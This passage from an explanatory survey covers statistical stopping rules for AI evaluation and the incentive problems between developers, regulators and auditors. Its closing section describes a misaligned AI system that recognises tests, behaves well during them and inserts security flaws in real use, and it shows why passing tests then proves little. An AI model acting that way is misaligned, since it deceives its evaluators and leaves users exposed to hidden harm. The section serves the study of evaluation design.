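| Optstop (Pilditch) | Estimate one score | Interval of a chosen width, unless the budget runs out or the width levels off | Random order, exchangeable items | 57–97% of about 2,000 trials |
| Group sequential testing (Arviv and colleagues) | Estimate a score or compare models | Stated confidence over all planned looks | Independent items, maximum number of looks set in advance | 80% at a margin of 2.5 points |
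| Active confidence sequences (Hsu and Shekhar) | Estimate one score | Stated confidence at every moment | Earlier models' answers to the same questions | No single figure; uniform sampling sometimes better |
| Adaptive testing with item response theory | Estimate ability | Depends on the fitted item model | Item difficulties from earlier models | Up to 90% of items |
| Cer-Eval (Wang and colleagues) | Estimate one score | Stated confidence at every moment, given a suitable grouping | Embeddings of the questions | 5–10% at the full test's margin on two benchmarks, 10–40% at 1.5 times the margin |
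| SySRs (Lyu and colleagues) | Find the best model | Performance bound that improves with model similarity | Fixed budget, same questions for every model | Cost cut by a factor of three |
| PULSE (Tolochinsky and colleagues) | Find the best model | Proven success guarantee at finite sample sizes | Scores that follow patterns across models and questions | Up to 46% of calls compared with UCB-E |
| GittinsEval (Xie and colleagues) | Find a good configuration at low cost | Optimal if only fully tested configurations are eligible | Prices, an exchange rate between money and score, independent configurations | Usually stops at 1–10% of the full cost |

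## When one party pays for the tests and another decides

The cost-based rule in the running example assumes that the same evaluator pays for the tests and suffers from the mistakes. In many cases, a developer pays for the tests and a regulator decides whether to allow the release. The developer may then give up long before the regulator would like, or stop as soon as it has just enough evidence to get approval.

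### A developer that can walk away

Suppose the regulator still loses 100 by releasing a bad system and 20 by holding back a safe one. The developer pays 0.05 for each test and gains 4 from a release, whether the system is safe or bad. Both start from even odds that the system is bad, and both see every result. The regulator announces how low that probability must be for release, and the developer can give up at any time.

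| Regulator releases when "bad" is less likely than | Straight passes needed | Developer gives up when "bad" is more likely than | Chance of releasing a safe system | Chance of releasing a bad system | Regulator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 19 | about 75% | 83% | 16% | 9.9 |
| 5% | 35 | about 60% | 69% | 3.5% | 4.8 |
| 1.1% | 54 | (never starts) | 0% | 0% | 10.0 |

At 16.7%, the regulator is indifferent between releasing a system and holding it. If this is the standard for release, a developer stops testing as soon as the regulator is barely willing to approve, so the regulator does hardly better than if it held every system without testing.

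A single evaluator that paid for its own tests would use the 1.1% standard, but under that standard the developer here never starts testing. Even with the best plan for when to quit, it would have only about a 31% chance of release, worth 1.2 on average, and would run about 31 tests on average, at a cost of 1.5. Without any tests, the regulator has to hold every system.

The 5% standard is much better for the regulator than either of the others, but it may be hard to keep. Once the probability of "bad" has fallen to 5%, the regulator would still like to see more tests before deciding, because it doesn't pay for them. A developer who expects this will assume the real standard is stricter than 5% and may not start testing. The regulator is therefore better off if it can commit to the 5% standard in advance.

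### Who should have the last word

Henry and Ottaviani's *Research and the Approval Process* (2019) analyses this conflict in general, with drug approval as its main example. The "informer" pays for research and always wants approval. The "evaluator" pays nothing and wants approval only if the product is good. The benchmark is a planner who controls both research and approval and maximises the sum of the two parties' payoffs. The planner faces Wald's problem, so its best plan has one fixed limit for approval and another for rejection.

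When one party pays for the tests and another decides, both limits depend on what each party can commit to. Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements and match each to a period of American drug regulation.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator can do | Standard for approval | When the informer gives up | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informer authority | Accept or refuse a single request | Most lenient: the evaluator's point of indifference | Latest | Before 1938 |
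| Evaluator commitment | Fix a standard before research starts | In between | In between | After 1962 |
| No commitment | Keep asking for more research | Strictest | Earliest | From 1938 |

Both parties prefer that the evaluator commit to an approval standard in advance. If the evaluator sets its standard slightly lower than it would without commitment, it loses very little on the products it approves, but the informer keeps testing for longer after bad news. The extra testing helps the evaluator more than the looser standard hurts it, and the informer gains from the better chance of approval.

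The choice between informer authority and evaluator commitment depends on how much research and delay cost. If both were free, evaluator commitment would be ideal, because the evaluator could insist on near certainty and the informer would never give up. Informer authority would let too many bad products through. In the running example with free tests, it would lead the regulator to release every safe system and almost one bad system in five.

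When research has a cost, the informer gives up too early under all three arrangements, and the problem is worst where the standard is strictest. The evaluator also ignores the informer's gain from approval, which the planner counts. In the running example, a planner who counted the developer's gain of 4 would be indifferent at a 20% probability of "bad" instead of 16.7%. If research is expensive enough, even the most lenient arrangement is stricter than the planner would be. Henry and Ottaviani prove that informer authority then produces a higher total payoff than evaluator commitment. The same is true when delay reduces payoffs enough or when the informer gains enough from approval.

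"Authority" here means that the evaluator cannot demand more tests before deciding. The evaluator can still refuse approval, so developers do not approve their own products.

This argument for informer authority is probably weaker for AI systems than for drugs, because it depends on research being expensive. Many AI tests cost thousands of dollars, while a clinical trial costs millions. The planner's sum also treats a dollar of the developer's profit as equal to a dollar of harm, and it includes only harm that the evaluator takes into account. If a system harms people whom the evaluator does not represent, the sum overstates the value of releasing it.

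A regulator that counts the developer's testing costs may even want less testing. Henry and Ottaviani show that if approval is very profitable, such a regulator should sometimes set a stricter standard to discourage trials with little social value. A regulator can also block a trial before it starts. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put on hold 8.9% of 1,410 applications for human trials, and it later allowed about half of the trials it had held.

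### Standards that change during testing

A fixed standard is simple, but a regulator who can commit to any rule can do better. In *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, which is also about drugs, McClellan (2022) studied what the regulator should do when the developer is about to quit. If the developer quits, the regulator gets nothing. By lowering the standard slightly, the regulator can keep the developer testing and still approve only when approval is worthwhile.

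Under McClellan's optimal rule, the standard stays the same while the results are reasonably good. Each time the evidence reaches a new low at which the developer would quit, the regulator lowers the standard just enough to keep the developer testing, and never raises it again. If the evidence becomes bad enough, the regulator rejects the product. In the running example, a regulator could start at 5% and move towards 16.7% after failures.

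Under McClellan's rule, products approved after a long trial are more likely to be bad than those approved quickly, because the regulator lowers the standard as the trial goes on. A buyer should therefore not take a long trial as a sign of extra care. In Wald's test with fixed boundaries, by contrast, the share of bad products among those approved does not depend on how long the test took.

The rule changes again if the developer has private information about the product before the trial. McClellan shows that the regulator can then offer a fast track with a lower initial standard. If the results fall below a set level, the developer may keep testing, but it leaves the fast track and the standard rises suddenly.

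The penalty for failing a test discourages developers from exaggerating their confidence. Suppose a fast track ends in release after 19 straight passes, and a single failure puts the developer on a stricter standard. A developer who is privately 90% sure that its system is safe has a 63% chance of completing the fast track. A developer who is only 30% sure has a 30% chance, so it has more to fear from the stricter standard. Raising the standard after a failure hurts both the regulator and an honest developer, but without that threat the regulator could not offer the low initial standard only to confident developers.

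### When a worthless product is worth submitting

A developer may know that its product is worthless and still submit it in the hope of a lucky result. If the test approves a worthless product with probability α, approval is worth *R*, and the test costs *C*, this gamble pays whenever

α*R* > *C*.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a drug trial that costs $10 million. After the trial, 5% of worthless drugs and 80% of effective ones are approved. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a worthless drug can expect only $5 million back, so it loses money on average by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company can expect $50 million back, an average gain of $40 million. If 20 worthless drugs were tested for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would be worthless. Reducing α, the approval rate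 for worthless drugs, to 0.5% would remove the incentive, because the expected return would fall back to $5 million.

AI tests are cheap, which makes this problem worse. For example, 300 trials at $10 each cost $3,000. If a release is worth $1 million, that cost deters a developer with a bad system only if α is below 0.3%.

Bates and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a licence that caps the developer's profit. The cap is the cost of the trial multiplied by an e-value, which averages at most 1 if the product is worthless. A developer with a worthless product can then expect to earn no more than it paid for the trial. They also prove the converse, that any contract that always removes the incentive to run a trial of a worthless product must have this form.

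Suppose a developer in the running example pays $10 million for a trial of 50 tests, and the regulator uses the likelihood ratio of "safe" to "bad" as the e-value.

| Failures in 50 tests | Cap on profit | Chance if the system is bad | Chance if it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $707 million | 0.5% | 36% |
| 1 | $130 million | 2.9% | 37% |
| 2 | $24 million | 7.8% | 19% |
| 3 | $4 million | 14% | 6% |
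| 4 or more | Under $1 million | 75% | 2% |

The average cap is $10 million for a bad system and $310 million for a safe one. A developer who knows its system is bad can therefore break even on average at best. The regulator does not need to know how common bad systems are or how much a release is worth.

The deterrent works on developers who care only about average profit and on those who dislike risk. It may not work on a manager who shares in the profits but loses investors' money if the trial fails. A more serious limitation for dangerous AI systems is that capping a developer's profit does not limit the damage from a bad system that gets through, which may be unrelated to what the developer earned.

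### Payments during a trial, subsidies and AI licences

Trials often produce useful results before they end. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the contract to a developer who can stop at any time, again with a drug regulator as the example. If the regulator pays only at the end, the reward can be the entry cost multiplied by a running e-value, such as the bettor's wealth in the gambling version of the running example.

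Payments during the trial are harder to design because the evidence may later weaken and the regulator cannot take the money back. Chugg and colleagues solve this by tying payments to milestones. A worthless product has at most a 1/*a* chance of ever reaching an e-value of *a*, so a promise to pay *r* at that point is worth at most *r*/*a* on average to its developer. If the entry cost is $10 million, the regulator can promise $50 million at an e-value of 10 and another $100 million at 20. Each promise is worth at most $5 million to the developer of a worthless product, so together they are worth no more than the entry cost. The contract assumes that the developer pays nothing for further tests after the entry cost, which is unrealistic for long AI tests that use a lot of computation.

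Sometimes the regulator has the opposite problem, and a good product may go untested because trials are too expensive. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments*, propose that the regulator refund part of the testing cost if the product is approved. Neither party knows at the start how good the product is. The developer runs trials in sequence, and the regulator multiplies the e-values from the trials together and approves the product once the result is high enough.

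Suppose testing costs $10 million in total, approval is worth $30 million to the developer, and the developer expects a 30% chance of approval. The expected return is $9 million, so the developer stays out. If the regulator promises to refund a share *s* of the cost on approval, the developer enters when

0.3 × (30 + 10*s*) > 10,

which means when *s* is above one third. A larger refund would cost the regulator more and change nothing unless it led the developer to test for longer.

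In simulations based on antibiotic data, this method raised the benefit to society by more than 35% compared with standard single-stage trials. The comparison changes both the subsidy and the timing of the tests, so the 35% is not the effect of the subsidy alone.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) applies these contracts to AI providers. A provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence, which caps the price it may charge according to its test results. The regulator wants every non-compliant provider to expect a loss and every compliant one to expect a profit.

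Some rules make this impossible. Suppose a rule requires at least 80% accuracy for each of two groups of users. One model is right 95% of the time for the first group and 70% for the second, and another model has the opposite results. Both models break the rule, but a provider who picks one of them at random for each query is right 82.5% of the time for both groups, and so complies.

Under any licence, the provider's expected earnings from this mixture are the average of what it would earn from the two models. If it cannot recover the entry fee with either model, it cannot recover it with the mixture. The regulator therefore has to let in a non-compliant provider or keep out a compliant one. Singh and colleagues prove that a licence scheme can separate the two kinds of provider only if every mixture of non-compliant results is also non-compliant and a technical condition on limits holds.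 A rule on average accuracy across all users meets this requirement, but a checklist of separate requirements usually does not. The regulator can treat all mixtures of non-compliant results as non-compliant, but some compliant providers will then stay out.

### Withheld results and random inspections

These contracts assume that the regulator sees all the results. Henry and Ottaviani note that their conclusions still hold if the developer sees the results first and can prove that the ones it discloses are real, provided the regulator knows how long the research lasted.

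In the running example, suppose a developer reports 35 passes. If the regulator knows that there were 40 tests, it can infer that the other five were failures, because the developer would have reported any further passes. The system is then almost certainly bad. If the regulator doesn't know the number of tests, the 35 passes are almost no evidence of whether the system is safe, because a developer needs about 39 tests on average to collect them with a bad system and about 36 with a safe one.

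A regulator may also hear nothing at all about a test. Let *t* be the probability that the developer ran it, and suppose the developer reports only good results. The likelihood ratio of silence is then

[1 − *t* + *t* × P(bad result | bad)] / [1 − *t* + *t* × P(bad result | safe)].

In the batch of 89 tests set for 5% errors, a bad system gets a bad result 95% of the time and a safe one 3.3% of the time. If the regulator is sure that the developer ran this batch, the developer's silence multiplies the odds that the system is bad by about 29. If the chance that the developer ran it is 50%, silence multiplies those odds by 1.9, and if the chance is 10%, by 1.1. Requiring developers to register tests before running them makes silence much more informative, even if they can keep the results secret.

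A regulator can also inspect developers to check their claims, but inspecting all of them may be too expensive. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study this problem for people who claim social benefits or credit. Suppose a false claim gains *G* more than an honest one, and anyone caught pays a penalty *F*. If the principal inspects a share *p* of claims at random, lying does not pay when

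*p* > *G*/*F*.

If a false safety claim gains a developer $1 million and the penalty is $10 million, inspecting slightly more than one developer in ten is enough to deter lying. With 100 developers and a cost of $200,000 per inspection, this costs a little over $2 million, compared with $20 million for inspecting everyone. The selection must be random, because developers who know they won't be inspected can lie safely.

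The regulator must also commit to the inspections. If the threat of inspection keeps everyone honest, the inspections find nothing, and the regulator will be tempted to skip them to save money. Once developers expect this, they start lying again. Das and colleagues assume that the principal can commit, and they judge each policy by the worst behaviour consistent with it. When *p* is exactly *G*/*F*, people are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and they may all lie, so the principal has to inspect slightly more often than *G*/*F*.

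Regulators may need to inspect AI developers much more often than Das and colleagues' model suggests, because the model assumes that an inspection always exposes a lie. If an inspection finds only half of the false claims, the regulator in the example above has to inspect more than two developers in ten. If the penalty is also only $2 million, even inspecting every developer only makes them indifferent between lying and telling the truth.

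### Who pays AI auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that philanthropists and AI companies fund most of the organisations that assess advanced AI systems. It estimates that only a few hundred people do this work full-time, most of them in specialised non-profits and government institutes.

The main objection to having the audited company pay is that it gives auditors a reason to please their clients. An auditor might expect $2 million from future contracts with a developer and see a 5% chance of being caught if it writes an overly favourable report. It would then expect to profit from writing one unless being caught would cost it more than $40 million. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits can become "rubber stamping", which they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis.

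They list several other possible sources of payment:

- insurers
- a fund run by a regulator
- business customers in high-stakes sectors
- a levy on the whole industry

Brundage and colleagues see particular promise in insurers and regulators. Insurers want accurate estimates of risk because they lose money if they underestimate it. But an insurer has reason to pay for another test only if the test could reduce its own losses, so it may stop testing too early when much of the possible harm falls outside the policy. Under a levy, an auditor's income doesn't depend on a particular client, but someone still has to choose the auditor and decide how much testing to pay for. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one arrangement, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

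Changing who pays would not solve the whole problem, because an assessor who takes no money from a developer may still soften its criticism to keep access to future models. Developers take part in most assessments voluntarily and negotiate the terms, including what the assessors may publish. Brundage and colleagues therefore also call for standard contracts, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers.

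European rules combine two approaches. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to obtain independent external evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. Signing is voluntary, and Brundage and colleagues note that Meta and Chinese AI companies have not signed. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access to the model, including its source code. The article, as adopted in 2024, does not charge the provider a fee, although the provider must pay for giving access. In a Commission evaluation, the same party therefore chooses the tests and reaches the verdict, as in Wald's problem.

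### When the system recognises the test

The tested system may behave differently during a test. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, software in diesel cars detected tests and temporarily reduced emissions. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that advanced AI systems could do something similar even if nobody programs them to. The evaluator faces the same problem whatever causes the difference in behaviour, so the argument does not depend on the system being conscious or having real intentions.

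Kovařík and colleagues begin with a simple argument for the safety of a coding assistant. The evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the system is misaligned, meaning it has harmful aims. A misaligned system would insert a security flaw in 1% of tasks. If the system passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000. But this calculation depends on the system behaving the same way in tests as in use. If a misaligned system recognises every test and behaves well, it passes as often as a harmless one. Each pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability of misalignment stays at 50% however many tests the system passes.

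One solution is to design tests that the system cannot distinguish from real use. A system that misbehaves in use will then also misbehave in tests. The evaluator needs separate evidence that the system cannot tell the difference, because passing the tests is not enough to show this.

Usually, the evaluator will not be sure whether a bad system could recognise the tests. Suppose a share *w* of bad systems in the running example can do so and then fail only 2% of tests, like safe ones. Starting from even odds, *n* straight passes change the odds of "bad" to

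*w* + (1 − *w*) × 0.918^*n*.

Only the second term shrinks as the system passes more tests. If *w* is 10%, the probability of "bad" cannot fall below about 9%, however many tests the system passes. The evaluator can still release the system at that level of risk, but cannot reach the 1.1% limit of the original cost-based rule. If *w* is above 20%, the probability never falls below 1/6, so the evaluator should hold the system back without buying any tests.
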